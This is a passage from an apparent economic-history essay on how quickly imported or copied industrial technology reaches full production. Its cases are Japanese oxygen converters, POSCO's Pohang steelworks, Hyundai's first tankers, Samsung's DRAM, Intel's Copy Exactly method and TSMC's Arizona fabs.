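Hot slag wears away a converter's lining, and the converter makes no steel while masons replace it. Better bricks made the lining last longer. Lynn counts this among the improvements to the process, but the plant data do not include lining life, so nobody can tell from them how much it added.

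Computer control dealt with a problem created by the converter's speed. An open-hearth crew had hours to take samples and correct a batch, while at one Japanese works the oxygen blow lasted eighteen minutes. A crew that stopped the blow too early or too late got the wrong carbon content or temperature. Steelworks first tried to speed up the analysis. One sent its samples 350 metres by pneumatic tube, and two others put an analyser underneath the converters. Steelmakers tried during the 1960s to build a shared computer system for running their furnaces, but succeeded only in 1973. Nakamura and Ohashi interpret the delay as a sign that firms still found it hard to transfer knowledge, even when they wanted to share it.

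Yawata shared the details of its lance and gas system with other Japanese steelmakers for free but charged foreign ones. West Germany adopted the gas system in 1963, and by the late 1970s U.S. Steel, Bethlehem, Armco and Inland were using both inventions under licence. Royalties on the gas system eventually exceeded what Japan had paid for the original process, although that was only 1.4 million dollars. Nakamura and Ohashi name no foreign licences for linings or computer control.

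Yawata made more than a fifth of Japan's converter steel, so as a user it met the faults every day and gained most from fixing them. That probably explains why it found these remedies before the inventor did. It is less clear why Yawata shared them so generously with other Japanese firms. It may have expected useful information in return, since the firms had set up a committee in 1958 to exchange operating results. The laser builders Collins studied had no such arrangement and held back details from their rivals.

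### Why the process spread so fast in Japan

Converters made 4.1 per cent of Japanese steel in 1957, overtook open hearths in 1965 and reached about 80 per cent in 1970. Nakamura and Ohashi also give 83.4 per cent for 1968, but that figure probably describes the largest firms. *Conversion of Open-Hearth Shops into Basic Oxygen Furnace Shops* (Toyoda, Nakajima and colleagues, 1968), written by engineers from Fuji Iron and Steel, gives a national share of 65 per cent for 1967.

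Growth alone could explain most of this. Japanese steel output grew by 15.2 per cent a year from 1957 to 1968, a 4.7-fold increase. If firms had kept all their old furnaces and met all the growth with converters, the converters' share would have reached 80 per cent. In an industry growing by 2 per cent a year, the same policy would have given them only about 20 per cent after eleven years. Tarr cites Meyer and Herregat's study of eleven rich countries, in which the growth of a country's steel industry was the strongest influence on how fast it adopted converters.

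The calculation is too simple, because Japanese firms kept building open hearths for a while and later tore many of them out. Fuji started its first converters in 1960, but that January it also started a new open hearth at its Muroran works. By mid-1968 Muroran made all its steel in converters, so the new open hearth was used for less than nine years. Fuji limited the cost of replacing old furnaces at Muroran and another works, Kamaishi, by keeping the buildings, cranes and chimneys. It went from dismantling an open hearth to test runs of a converter in about six months.

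The shortage of scrap made this worthwhile. Toyoda and colleagues mention Japan's scrap prices when they explain why converters did better there than anyone had expected, and Wada gives the shortage as the reason for building converters instead of more open hearths. Scrap affected every firm's decision throughout the period, whereas the licence was a small cost. Even a royalty of 25 cents would have been less than a quarter of Vaughan and Russell's highest estimate of a converter's savings. Nakamura and Ohashi attribute the rapid spread of converters to MITI's success in holding down the fee, but the ministry probably helped more by making sure every firm could get a licence.

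Shared engineering knowledge made the firms quicker to act. In 1949, eight companies jointly tested oxygen in an open hearth at Amagasaki, and all Japanese steelmakers then began using it regularly. So they had years of practice making oxygen and handling it around molten metal before they bought a converter. They were also highly skilled in general, and Kobori, in *Development of the Japanese Energy Saving Technology during 1920–1960*, found that by the early 1950s they used less fuel per ton than steelmakers in any other country.

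The Soviet Union shows that skill and early access are not enough for rapid adoption. Its engineers made steel commercially with a modified version of the process in 1956, a year before Yawata, but the plan for 1959 to 1965 still assigned 79 per cent of new steelmaking capacity to open hearths. A Soviet steel specialist attacked this choice in the trade press in 1961, and the argument apparently had to reach the top of the government before policy changed. Japanese firms made their own investment decisions, so a firm that judged the converter better could order one.

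### Were American firms slow?

The United States also had the process before Japan. McLouth Steel installed three 60-ton converters at Trenton, Michigan, in the mid-1950s, according to Invention & Technology's *Basic-Oxygen Steel Making Vessel*. The largest American firms were slower to adopt it, and the economists Walter Adams and Joel Dirlam criticised them for this in 1966. Several others argued that poor technology choices had made American steel less competitive.

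Two U.S. Steel employees, David Dilley and David McBride, replied that converters were attractive when a firm needed new furnaces, but did not justify scrapping modern open hearths. The arithmetic supports them. An existing open hearth is already paid for, so the savings in running costs must cover the whole cost of the converter that replaces it. Vaughan and Russell put that cost at 18 dollars per ton of capacity, and the saving was at most 1.10 dollars a year. Over a twenty-year life, that is a return of at most about 2 per cent, less than a firm could earn by leaving the money in the bank.

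Tarr therefore divides the growth in converter output by the growth in all steel output, instead of using converters' share of output. A result above 100 per cent means converters supplied all the growth and also replaced some older furnaces.

| Country | 1956–64 | 1964–74 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Austria | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Japan | 61.3% | 99.7% |
| United States | 131.8% | 356.1% |

American managers did better than Japanese ones on this measure in both periods, and more than a third of Japan's growth up to 1964 came from other kinds of furnace. But the measure is biased towards industries that hardly grow. An industry that expands by 1 million tons while installing 3 million tons of converters scores 300 per cent, while one that expands by 50 million tons using only converters scores 100. The measure also counts only net changes, so if one firm had built a poorly chosen open hearth in 1957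 and another had closed one, the score would not have changed.

Waiting had some advantages too. Open hearths could adjust their output more easily when demand changed, according to *Productivity, Capital Utilization, and Intra-firm Diffusion*, a study of Japanese plants. A firm with unsteady orders therefore had a reason to keep some. A firm that waited until after 1962 could also start with the better lance and gas system. It had to pay Yawata for them, but it avoided several years of slopping and dust.

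The critics have a stronger case against new open hearths. Tarr, who mostly defends the American firms, concludes that nobody should have built one after 1956, when the converter had been in commercial use for four years. In 1960 it therefore made sense to keep a good open hearth in Pittsburgh, but building a new one was a mistake there, as it was at Muroran.

### What a beginner would have lacked

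A country without a steel industry could have bought the same licence and documents, but it would still have needed blast furnaces that delivered iron of steady composition, a plant to make oxygen, chemists who could analyse a sample in minutes, and mills to roll the steel. Before Yawata built its first large converter, it already had the iron, the chemists, the mills and years of practice with oxygen. These gave it the absorptive capacity to use the licence. Japanese firms later passed on some of that capacity when they helped South Korea start making steel.

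The rest of the works also made faults easier to trace. If a converter at Yawata made bad steel, the engineers could send the same iron to an open hearth and see whether the fault lay in the iron or in the new process. The managers at Stalingrad had new machines, new workers and unreliable steel all at once, so they could not make this comparison.

A forecaster who wants to use Yawata's start-up time of about six months should therefore check that the recipient already runs the steps before and after the new one. The forecast should also include time for testing, because Yawata spent two years on trial batches before it began to build.

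## From foreign-built plants to own designs: South Korea, 1965 to 1990

South Korea in the 1960s had almost none of the advantages that made Yawata's converters easy to start. The government founded a national steel company, now called POSCO, in 1968. *Technological Learning from Japan in the Construction of Pohang Steelworks* (Abe, 2025) reports that none of its founding staff had seen an integrated steelworks, which turns ore into finished steel on one site. By the late 1990s POSCO had overtaken Nippon Steel in output, and Korean firms were also among the world leaders in ships and memory chips.

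All three industries started with foreign designs and foreign teachers. Koreans learned to run the plants much sooner than they learned to design new ones, so a forecaster needs to treat these as two separate dates.

### Pohang steel

In October 1967 the government signed a contract with a consortium of seven Western firms for a steelworks at Pohang, on the south-east coast, to make 600,000 tons a year. The consortium broke up in 1969. The Korea Times (2011) attributes the breakup to the consortium's unwieldy membership and its failure to raise 100 million dollars. POSCO's president, Park Tae-joon, recalled in The Christian Science Monitor's *Empire of steel* that the World Bank had called Korea incapable of having an integrated steel mill.

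The plan was also poor. According to Abe, it included no coke ovens, so POSCO would have had to import all its coke, and the furnace was small by the standards of the day. The World Bank expected the steel to cost far more than the world price. Its verdict was therefore as much a judgment of this design as of Korea.

The failed plan did give POSCO a head start. In February 1968 the government hired three Japanese steelmakers to help it check the Western proposal. A Korean team went through the draft in Pittsburgh with Japanese advisers, who found more than a hundred problems. From that November, eight of POSCO's staff spent up to five months at Japanese steelworks, where they sat beside the plant managers and attended the morning meetings. Another fourteen followed in 1969. When the consortium collapsed, some of these people wrote a new plan for 1.03 million tons a year. In December 1969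 Japan agreed to help pay for it, partly with money it already owed Korea under a 1965 settlement.

The Japanese firms delivered the basic design in March 1970. They reduced the size of the converters and replaced continuous casting with the older method of pouring ingots, because money was short and beginners would have struggled with the newest equipment. Japan cast only 5.6 per cent of its own steel continuously at the time. The firms' report also explained how they had calculated the size of each important piece of equipment, whereas drawings normally give only the results. POSCO's engineers later used these methods to design expansions themselves.

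POSCO hired the builders and controlled the schedule itself instead of buying a turnkey plant, while Japanese suppliers designed the equipment and supervised its installation. Every Japanese adviser had a Korean counterpart who followed him around the site, and Korean engineers often stayed with one department from planning to operation. Kim Jong-jin, for example, trained in Japan in 1968, helped plan the mill that rolls hot steel into strip, oversaw its installation, led a group of its trainees in Japan and then managed the mill.

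*Pohang Iron and Steel Company Ltd*, an encyclopedia article, gives the Koreans much less credit than Abe does. It describes the Japanese as handling virtually every detail of the first phase, with Korean engineers only helping to inspect specifications. Abe relies heavily on company histories and memoirs, which may exaggerate the Korean role. But even if the Korean engineers made no decisions, they could still have learned a lot by following the engineers who did.

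The strip mill opened in October 1972, nine months before the rest of the works, and ran on imported slabs. Opening it early brought in money and let its crews practise before they had to roll steel from an untried furnace. POSCO had sent 152 rolling trainees to Japan, and at the end of their course they ran a Japanese mill by themselves while Park watched.

Construction went less smoothly. Foundation piles jammed in gravel or snapped, probably because the builders had moved them to the site before the concrete had hardened. A construction chief from the Japanese works at Muroran showed the crews how to clear the gravel with a jet of water. The Japanese thought a three-month delay was unavoidable, but Park set a quota of 800 cubic metres of concrete a day and had his managers, including office staff, take daily turns in charge. They made up much of the lost time.

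The furnace produced its first iron on 9 June 1973, according to The Korea Times (2010), and the works formally opened on 3 July. *Case Study of POSCO* (Lee and Lee, 2009) gives an "output-to-input rate" of 0.57 in the first month, 1.05 in the second, 1.33 in the third and 1.45 in the fourth. This is probably the daily tonnage of iron per cubic metre of furnace, a standard measure, because a yield cannot be higher than 1. The monthly gains shrank, which fits other accounts that the works reached full production within four months. The Japanese had expected this to take at least twelve months.

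The annual figures are consistent with this. Lee and Lee put the operating rate at 44.5 per cent in 1973 and 114 per cent in 1974. If the 1973 figure compares output with a full year's capacity, the works averaged about 79 per cent of its design rate from the first iron to the end of December. That is a much faster start than at the Stalingrad tractor plant, which took about 22 months to reach its design rate.

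The cautious design made this easier. The plant exceeded its rated capacity by 14 per cent in its first full year, so the rating was probably low to begin with. POSCO also used a lot of labour. In 1975 it needed 32.65 hours per ton of steel shipped, about three times as many as Japan. It could afford this because its labour cost only about 7 dollars a ton in 1973, compared with 24 in Japan. By 1984 it had cut the figure to 9.62 hours, still about 50 per cent more than Japan.

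### Building the next phases

POSCO expanded its Pohang steelworks three times and then built a second at Gwangyang. The table combines Lee and Lee's figures with completion dates from Abe and Korea University.

| Stage | Completed | Capacity added (million tons a year) | Local share of equipment and materials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pohang 1 | July 1973 | 1.03 | 12.5% |
| Pohang 2 | May 1976 | 1.57 | 15.5% |
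| Pohang 3 | December 1978 | 2.90 | 22.6% |
| Pohang 4 | February 1981 | 3.00 | 38.3% |
| Gwangyang 1 | May 1987 | 2.70 | 49.4% |
| Gwangyang 4 | October 1992 | 3.30 | 63.1% |

The need for foreign instructors fell much faster than the need for foreign machines. Abe reports that foreign instructors worked 119,007 person-days on the first phase of POSCO's steelworks and 64,200 on the second. Per thousand tons of new capacity, the figure fell by about 65 per cent, from 116 person-days to 41. Repetition helped, because POSCO bought the main units for both phases from the same Japanese makers.

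POSCO then tried to build the third phase without help, apart from the basic design, but the project was nearly twice as large as the second phase, and POSCO had to call the Japanese back partway through. It built Gwangyang almost independently from the mid-1980s, some seventeen years after its first trainees went to Japan, but still imported about half of the equipment and materials for the first stage.

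### Hyundai's first tankers

Chung Ju-yung, who ran the Hyundai construction group, had never built a ship when he decided to start with supertankers. A Japanese government team judged large-scale shipbuilding in Korea unviable, and Japanese shipbuilders then turned down a joint venture. In September 1971 he signed a contract with A&P Appledore, a British consultancy so new that it had no technical office to show him when he first visited. It agreed to design the yard, help find customers and recruit foreign managers. The Scottish shipbuilder Scott Lithgow would supply drawings for a 260,000-ton tanker and train Hyundai's staff. The Greek shipowner George Livanos ordered two of the tankers.

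The first 27 trainees reached Scotland in March 1972 for a course of up to 26 weeks. All had degrees, but only five had worked in shipbuilding. They bought the largest photocopier they could find and copied everything the contract allowed, including planning documents and instructions for the shop floor. They also sent daily reports to Ulsan, where the yard was under construction, and their colleagues there wrote back with more questions. This exchange probably filled some gaps that the trainees would not have noticed until they got home.

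Hyundai still had trouble using the drawings. Ship drawings are broader and less exact than the engineering drawings most of its staff knew, because experienced shipbuilders can fill in the missing details. Scott Lithgow's drawings were also in imperial units, while Hyundai worked in metric. A later president of the shipyard recalled that early problems, including poor control of steel plate stocks, led to some waste.

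Hyundai hired Kurt Schou, the technical director of a Danish tanker yard, as the shipyard's first president, and he brought four Danish engineers with him. The first building to open was a training centre under an English director. Its full course lasted six months, compared with five years for a British apprenticeship, but this overstates the difference in training because British yards used apprentices as cheap labour.

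Work on the first tanker began in March 1973, before the yard was finished. The large gantry crane was not ready, so Chung's men lowered a 50-ton section of the bow into the dock on a trailer, with a bulldozer holding it back. When they tried to join the front and rear of the ship, the two did not fit. Scott Lithgow had joined its own first tanker perfectly, even though it had to join the parts afloat. The parts must match along the whole width of the hull, and small errors in many sections can add up to a large one at the join.

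HD Hyundai Heavy Industries says it completed the yard and built the tanker in two years and three months from March 1972, which would be June 1974. But Livanos did not receive the first ship until that autumn, about three months late, mainly because of problems installing the machinery. The second ship was even less complete at its launch, with no propeller and its final colour painted only on the side facing the guests.

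Livanos refused the second tanker because it was late, and a Hong Kong owner refused two others. The refusals are weak evidence about the ships' quality, because the oil crisis had ruined the tanker market and owners were looking for excuses to cancel. Hyundai used the three ships to start its own shipping line. Learning from the first two ships did not quickly make the yard punctual. Four more tankers, for other customers, were also late, even though Hyundai now had drawings and training from Kawasaki of Japan.

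Shifts lasted sixteen hours, and in 1973 accidents killed 34 workers and seriously injured 841. Schou, Hyundai's foreign president, left in April 1976 and a Korean replaced him. The company had taken about three and a half years to manage without a foreigner in the job.

### Samsung's memory chips

A dynamic random-access memory chip, or DRAM, holds data while a computer is running. Each generation stores about four times as much as the one before, and a firm that is late with a new generation has to sell it after the price has fallen. Chips were a harder target than steel or tankers because the design Samsung copied would soon be out of date.

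Foreign firms began assembling and testing semiconductors in Korea in 1965, according to SemiWiki. That work taught Koreans little about the harder job of making the chips. An adviser who visited in 1967 noted a general lack of clean-room technology, which keeps dust off the circuits.

Samsung bought half of a small chip maker, Korea Semiconductor, in 1974 and the rest in 1980. *The Fab visualizations*, an online history, describes the company's plant as making simple chips for televisions and household appliances, mostly under Japanese licences. The plant gave Samsung a building, a few hundred trained workers and some experience of running a production line. A review of the business then led Samsung to concentrate on DRAM, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Key Figures Behind Korea's D-RAM Success*.

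In 1983 Samsung licensed the design of a 64K chip, which stores about 64,000 bits, from Micron, a small American firm. It also hired Korean engineers who had trained and worked in the United States. They could explain American methods in Korean and knew many details that no licence would have covered. Samsung had a working chip by the end of the year. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years* reports that Samsung also built a factory in six months instead of the usual two to three years, and cut its lag behind the leaders from ten years to four. A lag of about four years is plausible, because the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan dates the start of Hitachi's 64K project to July 1978.

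A working chip shows that the design and process can succeed at least once, but not that the factory can make millions cheaply. A better sign is that Samsung's next chip, the 256K, passed IBM's quality tests. Those tests were demanding; when IBM considered an earlier Hitachi chip, Hitachi had to prepare thousands of samples and wait more than six months for an answer.

Samsung kept investing through a collapse in memory prices in 1985. It had made its first profit on memory by 1988, caught up with the leaders at the 16-megabit chip in 1990 and produced the first 64-megabit chip in 1992, according to *FAB / VOL. II*. In August 1994 it announced the first fully working 256-megabit chip. Lee Jong Gil, the head of the research centre that made it, had a doctorate from the University of Notre Dame and six years' experience in American firms. Most of his colleagues had also trained in the United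 States (Los Angeles Times, 1994).

According to IMD's *Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd. (A)*, Samsung became the largest memory maker within ten years of 1983. Counting from the purchase of Korea Semiconductor in 1974 adds nine years. The 1983 date is fairer for forecasting how long a firm that already has a chip line would take, and the 1974 date is fairer for a firm starting from nothing.

Other firms now want Samsung's know-how. South Korean prosecutors say a Chinese memory maker hired former Samsung employees to obtain a written recipe of about 600 manufacturing steps, with temperatures and pressures. TechSpot reports that Samsung spent five years and more than a billion dollars developing the process, and that the Chinese firm was mass-producing advanced chips by 2023. If the prosecutors are right, the firm got both the recipe and people who knew how to use it, so we can't tell from this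 case how much the recipe alone would have helped.

### Deliberate crises and shop-floor engineers

Linsu Kim, a Korean management scholar, argued in *Imitation to Innovation* (1997) that firms in a latecomer country first acquire a mature foreign technology, then absorb it until they can run and adapt it, and finally improve it. Firms at the technological frontier move in the opposite direction, from research to new products to routine production.

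The order also holds within a construction project. Abe cites the economist Akira Suehiro, who argued that learners take over a project's stages in reverse, starting with the trial run, then installation and detailed design, and finally the basic design. POSCO followed this order closely.

Kim thought absorptive capacity depends on both what people already know and how hard they work at learning. Managers can raise that effort by creating a crisis, such as by announcing a target that everyone knows the firm cannot meet with its present skills. Samsung's six-month factory is one example. Park told his staff at Pohang that if they failed, they should all turn right and jump into the sea.

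Urgency alone explains little, because Stalingrad was also under urgent pressure. The difference lay partly in how managers handled mistakes. At Stalingrad they sent rejected parts to the assembly line. Lee and Lee report that when Park found serious flaws in a structure at Pohang that was already 80 per cent complete, he had it blown up. Kim also studied mostly firms that survived. A crisis that teaches one firm to make chips may bankrupt another, whose learning methods are then unlikely to be studied.

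The economist Alice Amsden put more weight on the state and on ordinary engineers. In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), she argued that the Korean government gave firms cheap credit and protection but demanded results, especially exports, and was willing to withdraw support from firms that failed. She saw salaried engineers as the key figures inside the firm, because a firm using borrowed technology competes mainly by running it well and so needs its best people on the shop floor.

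Pohang fits her account of engineers, although Abe thinks such explanations focus too much on running a plant and leave out how POSCO learned to plan and buy one. It fits the account of state discipline less well, because any government would have been reluctant to close its only integrated steelworks. In Hyundai's case, some of the discipline came from abroad. The British export credit agency refused to guarantee a loan until Chung could show a contract with a real shipowner, and that contract required him to repay the instalments with interest if the ships were late.

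### Measuring the effects on firms and industries

Kim and Amsden worked mainly from case studies, which cannot show how firms would have done without foreign technology. To estimate this, Jaedo Choi and Younghun Shim's *Technology Adoption and Late Industrialization* compares Korean firms whose contracts for foreign technology went ahead with similar firms whose contracts fell through for reasons on the foreign side, such as the supplier's financial trouble. Firms needed government approval for these contracts, so the archives record which firms bought which technology.

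This comparison is much fairer than comparing buyers with all other firms, because both groups wanted foreign technology and had found a seller. Choi and Shim find that the firms that got the technology grew faster and became more productive. Other firms nearby also gained, perhaps because engineers changed jobs or suppliers learned to meet higher standards.

One reason for caution is that cancelled contracts are rare, so the comparison group is small. Another is that a foreign firm that has come to doubt its partner may give its own troubles as a polite excuse for leaving. The study also measures sales and productivity over years, so it doesn't show how long a plant took to start up.

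Choi and Shim also build a model in which each firm that adopts foreign technology makes adoption more worthwhile for its neighbours. In this model, a temporary subsidy can have permanent effects by getting enough firms to adopt. They conclude that without the subsidies of the 1970s, Korea's heavy industry would have ended up smaller. That conclusion depends on the model much more than the comparison of contracts does.

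In *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025), Nathan Lane studies the wider policy, under which the government directed cheap credit and other support to steel and other metals, shipbuilding, chemicals, machinery and electronics from 1973 to 1979. He compares these industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing before, during and after the policy. The targeted industries grew faster, became stronger exporters and kept their lead after the policy ended. Industries that bought their products also gained, but Lane found less evidence that their suppliers did. Lower prices were one way buyers could gain. Lee and Lee report that POSCO sold steel in Korea for 10 to 20 per cent less than imports cost.

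Lane points out that officials chose these industries largely for military reasons, because the United States was withdrawing troops and Korea wanted its own arms industry. That makes it less likely that they picked industries that were about to boom anyway. But cheap credit for shipyards left less credit for textile mills, so part of the gap may come from slower growth in the industries that the government did not favour. The study is therefore better evidence that the policy changed what Korea made than that it made the whole country richer.

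### Slow transfers and willing teachers

People study South Korea's steel, ships and chips because those industries succeeded, but some other ventures struggled. At Changwon, a private group built a huge plant for power-station equipment in the late 1970s but could not find enough orders, and the state took it over in 1980. Hyundai started making memory chips in the same year as Samsung and opened a laboratory in California, but it had no older chip plant to build on. It struggled to get its designs into production and spent part of the 1980s making chips for an American company.

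Abe describes slower transfers in other countries. Starting in the late 1950s, Turkey bought steelworks and got them running, but its engineers did not learn to design them, so it needed foreign help again for each expansion. At the Usiminas steelworks in Brazil, which opened in the 1960s, Japanese engineers remained directly responsible for production for some time after full operation began. Ownership may explain why the transfer was slower there than at POSCO, because Japanese investors owned part of Usiminas and had a reason to keep control. The quality of the teaching probably does not explain it, since both companies had Japanese teachers. In Indonesia, where staff learned only how to operate imported cement plants, the plants' output often declined afterwards.

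Korea was also lucky in its teachers. Some Japanese leaders believed the region could not have peace without economic development. Mitsubishi had never exported a strip mill and wanted a first foreign customer. Scott Lithgow expected only about 80,000 pounds at the start for teaching Hyundai, a future rival, and more as Hyundai built ships. By the 1980s, POSCO was expanding so much that European and Japanese equipment makers were eager to sell to it, and it could make them share technology with Korean firms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Forging an Economic Miracle*.

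After Korean agents kidnapped the opposition politician Kim Dae-jung in Tokyo in August 1973, Japan became reluctant to finance Pohang's second phase, and POSCO had to buy some of the equipment from Western firms. By then it knew enough to do so, but the same dispute four years earlier might have stopped the project.

Samsung's advantage would be the hardest to reproduce quickly, because it came from decades of emigration. Korean students had gone to American universities, and many had stayed to work in American industry, so Samsung could hire people with ten or twenty years of preparation that it had not paid for. A government with money but no such emigrants would have to hire foreigners or wait while its own people gained experience.

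### Which preparations saved time

The Pohang steelworks and Hyundai's Ulsan shipyard both sent people abroad before opening, brought in foreign supervisors and worked under extreme pressure. The steelworks reached its design rate in months, but the shipyard was still delivering tankers late after several ships. This is partly because a steelworks repeats the same operations every day, while a shipyard finishes only a few tankers a year, so its crews get much less practice.

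But Pohang's preparation was also better matched to the plant. Its rolling crews trained on the mill that Pohang's was modelled on. Hyundai's trainees learned in a yard that built tankers in two halves because it lacked room, and then had to use a different method in Ulsan. Pohang's strip mill ran for about eight months before the furnace started, whereas Hyundai was still digging its docks when it began to build ships in them. Building the docks and ships at the same time brought Hyundai's first delivery forward, probably by a year or more, so it may have been worth the trouble with the first two ships.

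Choosing familiar equipment probably helped too, though nobody knows how much. POSCO added continuous casting in its second phase, when its crews already knew how to make the steel to be cast.

These preparations also take time. POSCO sent its first trainees to Japan in November 1968, and its Pohang works reached full production around October 1973. A forecast that uses Pohang's four-month start-up should also include the almost five years of learning before it, unless the new plant can hire people who have already learned the work elsewhere.

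## Copying a firm's own plant in another country: chips, batteries, phones and cars

POSCO and Samsung depended on foreign teachers, who could have refused to help. A firm that copies its own plant abroad owns the design and the records, can order the same machines, and can tell its best engineers to answer every question. If the copy still starts late, the cause must be something that ownership doesn't provide, such as local builders, suppliers, permits and visas, or know-how that the firm's staff don't realise they have.

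### Intel's "Copy Exactly!"

Chips are a hard test of copying because each one goes through hundreds of steps, and a small fault in any of them can ruin it. In the 1980s the American chipmaker Intel found that yield, the share of chips that work, started high at the plant that developed a process, fell whenever the process moved to a new plant, and eventually recovered to the old level or better. Fong (1998), in *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces*, a thesis based on work inside the company, reports that staff called this pattern the "Intel U".

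The new plants were partly to blame, because they tried to improve the process as they installed it. Each had to match a list of electrical and physical results but could choose its own machines and methods. Craig Barrett, who ran Intel's manufacturing, recalled that six plants with nominally the same technology used different equipment and recipes, which made it nearly impossible to move a product between them. In *Copy Exactly* (Barrett 2009), he describes telling 21 senior managers that all the factories would now be the same. When one asked whether they could vote on it, he made clear that he would overrule them.

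From then on, Intel matched its plants' inputs instead of their results. The plants had the same machines, recipes, air conditioning, paint and floor tiles, and even the same pipe lengths and bends. Engineers copied many settings that nobody could explain. A particular bend probably makes no difference, but it might affect the flow of a gas, and copying it is easier than finding out. Copying such details is a practical way to transfer what Collins called unrecognized knowledge.

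Keeping plants identical also makes faults easier to trace. Settings can interact, so a plant that changes 10 of them has 45 pairs of changes that might cause trouble, and one that changes 100 has 4,950. If a plant has deliberately changed nothing and its yield is still low, its engineers only have to find what they failed to copy.

Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, compare two of Intel's production ramps. In the last ramp before Intel adopted the Copy Exactly method, yield dropped after the process moved from the development plant to the new plants. In a later ramp that used the method, yield at the new plants continued along the development plant's rising curve. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, says "uncontrolled engineering innovation" held back the earlier ramp and reports better output in three later generations.

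Gasser worked for Intel, and the company's foundation helped pay for Terwiesch and Xu's study. Barrett says Intel also trained the whole company in statistical process control in the late 1980s. The method probably reduced the drop in yield, but some of the improvement may have come from that training.

### The price of changing nothing

Terwiesch and Xu use a model to work out when a freeze is worthwhile. In simplified form,

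knowledge = starting knowledge + *a* × (learning effort so far) − *b* × (process changes so far).

Yield rises with knowledge, though each addition helps less than the one before. Changing the process lowers costs later but makes some of what the staff have learned obsolete. In one numerical example with little starting knowledge, the most profitable plan is to leave the process unchanged for the first two periods while putting a lot of effort into learning, and then start improving it.

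A freeze is most useful when the process is hard to learn and easily disrupted, and when the product will soon be out of date. It would make less sense for a cement works, where the staff understand the process well and the product will sell for decades.

One drawback is that the copied plants must use the same machines as the development plant even after better ones come out. An equipment seller quoted by Terwiesch and Xu said Intel had some of the oldest equipment in the business. Most competitors knew about the method but chose to keep changing their processes while increasing production. Barrett admitted that the rule drove many Intel engineers nuts because they wanted to adjust their own plants.

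Another drawback is the time it takes to approve a change. Fong followed a proposal about furnaces that heat batches of wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made. Each furnace had a rack that could hold the next batch. Intel had used the racks in two earlier generations of the process, and its output plans for the new generation depended on them. Engineers at the development plant wanted to start each batch before anyone had measured the last one. The other plants feared losing two batches instead of one, and the committee chose the more cautious version.

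A reviewer then asked whether wafers gathered dust in the rack. Nobody had any data, even after two generations of use, so the engineers ran a test. Someone else asked whether heat from the furnace might grow oxide on the waiting wafers, so they tested that too. Neither test found a significant problem. The proposal went through three committees. Fong suspected that somebody had already done the dust test, but engineers couldn't search the archive. He estimated the avoidable delay at about a week.

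These committees reviewed more than 75 papers a week, so Intel was still improving its processes. Changes came later and took more paperwork, but Intel then made each approved change at every plant that used the process.

### TSMC in Arizona

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips, nearly all of them in Taiwan. In 1996 it decided to build its first American plant, WaferTech in Washington State, and expected costs there to be close to those in Taiwan. TSMC was copying its own process, but operations still took four years to become normal, and profit margins on identical products stayed 20 to 25 per cent lower than in Taiwan (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025, *TSMC Overseas Fabs*).

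TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and began building in 2021. According to *Apple's Chip Partner TSMC to Begin Mass Production of 5nm Chips* (2021), which summarises reporting by Nikkei Asia, the first engineers hired for Arizona arrived in Taiwan for training in late April 2021. That was almost three years before the planned start of production. Many experienced people also moved to Arizona, and by mid-2024 roughly half of the site's 2,200 employees reportedly came from Taiwan.

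The table shows how the dates for the first three fabs (chip factories) have changed. Each process name labels a generation of technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

| Fab | Process | First target | Later target | Result or latest plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4 nm | Early 2024 | 2025 | High volume since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | Second half of 2027 |
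| Third | 2 nm and A16 | End of the decade | Unchanged | Tools from September 2027, volume by the end of the decade |

TSMC's first Arizona fab was about nine months late. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) attributes the delay to a shortage of people who could install advanced equipment, and to trouble over safety and management that ended with a union agreement in late 2023. Installing the equipment takes a different kind of know-how from running the process. TSMC brought in long-term contractors from Taiwan, and Patel and colleagues count three Taiwanese firms among the five main builders.

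Permits take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan. If planners allow for the extra time, it lengthens the schedule without making the plant late, so a forecaster who counts only missed deadlines would overlook it.

In October 2024 the head of TSMC's Arizona company said its early yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues give two reasons to discount this. TSMC had already been running the process in volume in Taiwan for more than two years, so its engineers there had worked out the settings before the transfer. Arizona's early chips were also small, around 100 square millimetres, while a fab in Taiwan was making some chips of nearly 800.

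Chip size affects yield because a larger chip is more likely to contain a flaw. If flaws fall at random, averaging one per ten square centimetres, about 90 per cent of the small chips will have none, compared with 45 per cent of the large ones. In 2026 the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* described the yields as comparable to Taiwan's, which is still a strong result for a first copy.

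A fab in high-volume production can still be well short of its design capacity. *TSMC Arizona*, an online encyclopedia article, gives the starting rate as 10,000 wafers a month, with 30,000 planned. 何 (2026), in *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元*, reports revenue of just over 40 billion Taiwan dollars for the second quarter of 2026, or about 1.25 billion US dollars. At an assumed price of 15,000 to 20,000 US dollars a wafer, that revenue implies roughly 21,000 to 28,000 wafers a month, which suggests that the fab was still somewhat below its planned rate about a year and a half after high-volume production began.

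Suppliers have also caused trouble. TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan, but in Arizona it relies on the gas company Linde to run them. In 2025 an outage at Linde's facility sent impure gas into the fab and ruined millions of dollars' worth of wafers. The fab's quarterly profit fell from about $140 million to $1.4 million, though other costs may have contributed. Some of Arizona's AI chips must also be sent to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins chips together and connects them to the rest of the machine. A forecast of finished processors therefore needs to include packaging capacity as well as wafer output.

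### Is the second Arizona fab faster?

TSMC held a ceremony for the arrival of tools at its first Arizona fab in December 2022, about two years before high-volume production began there. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the second fab was due to receive its tools from the fourth quarter of 2026. If the second fab reaches volume production on schedule, it will do so 7 to 14 months after its tools start arriving, even though its process is more advanced than the first fab's.

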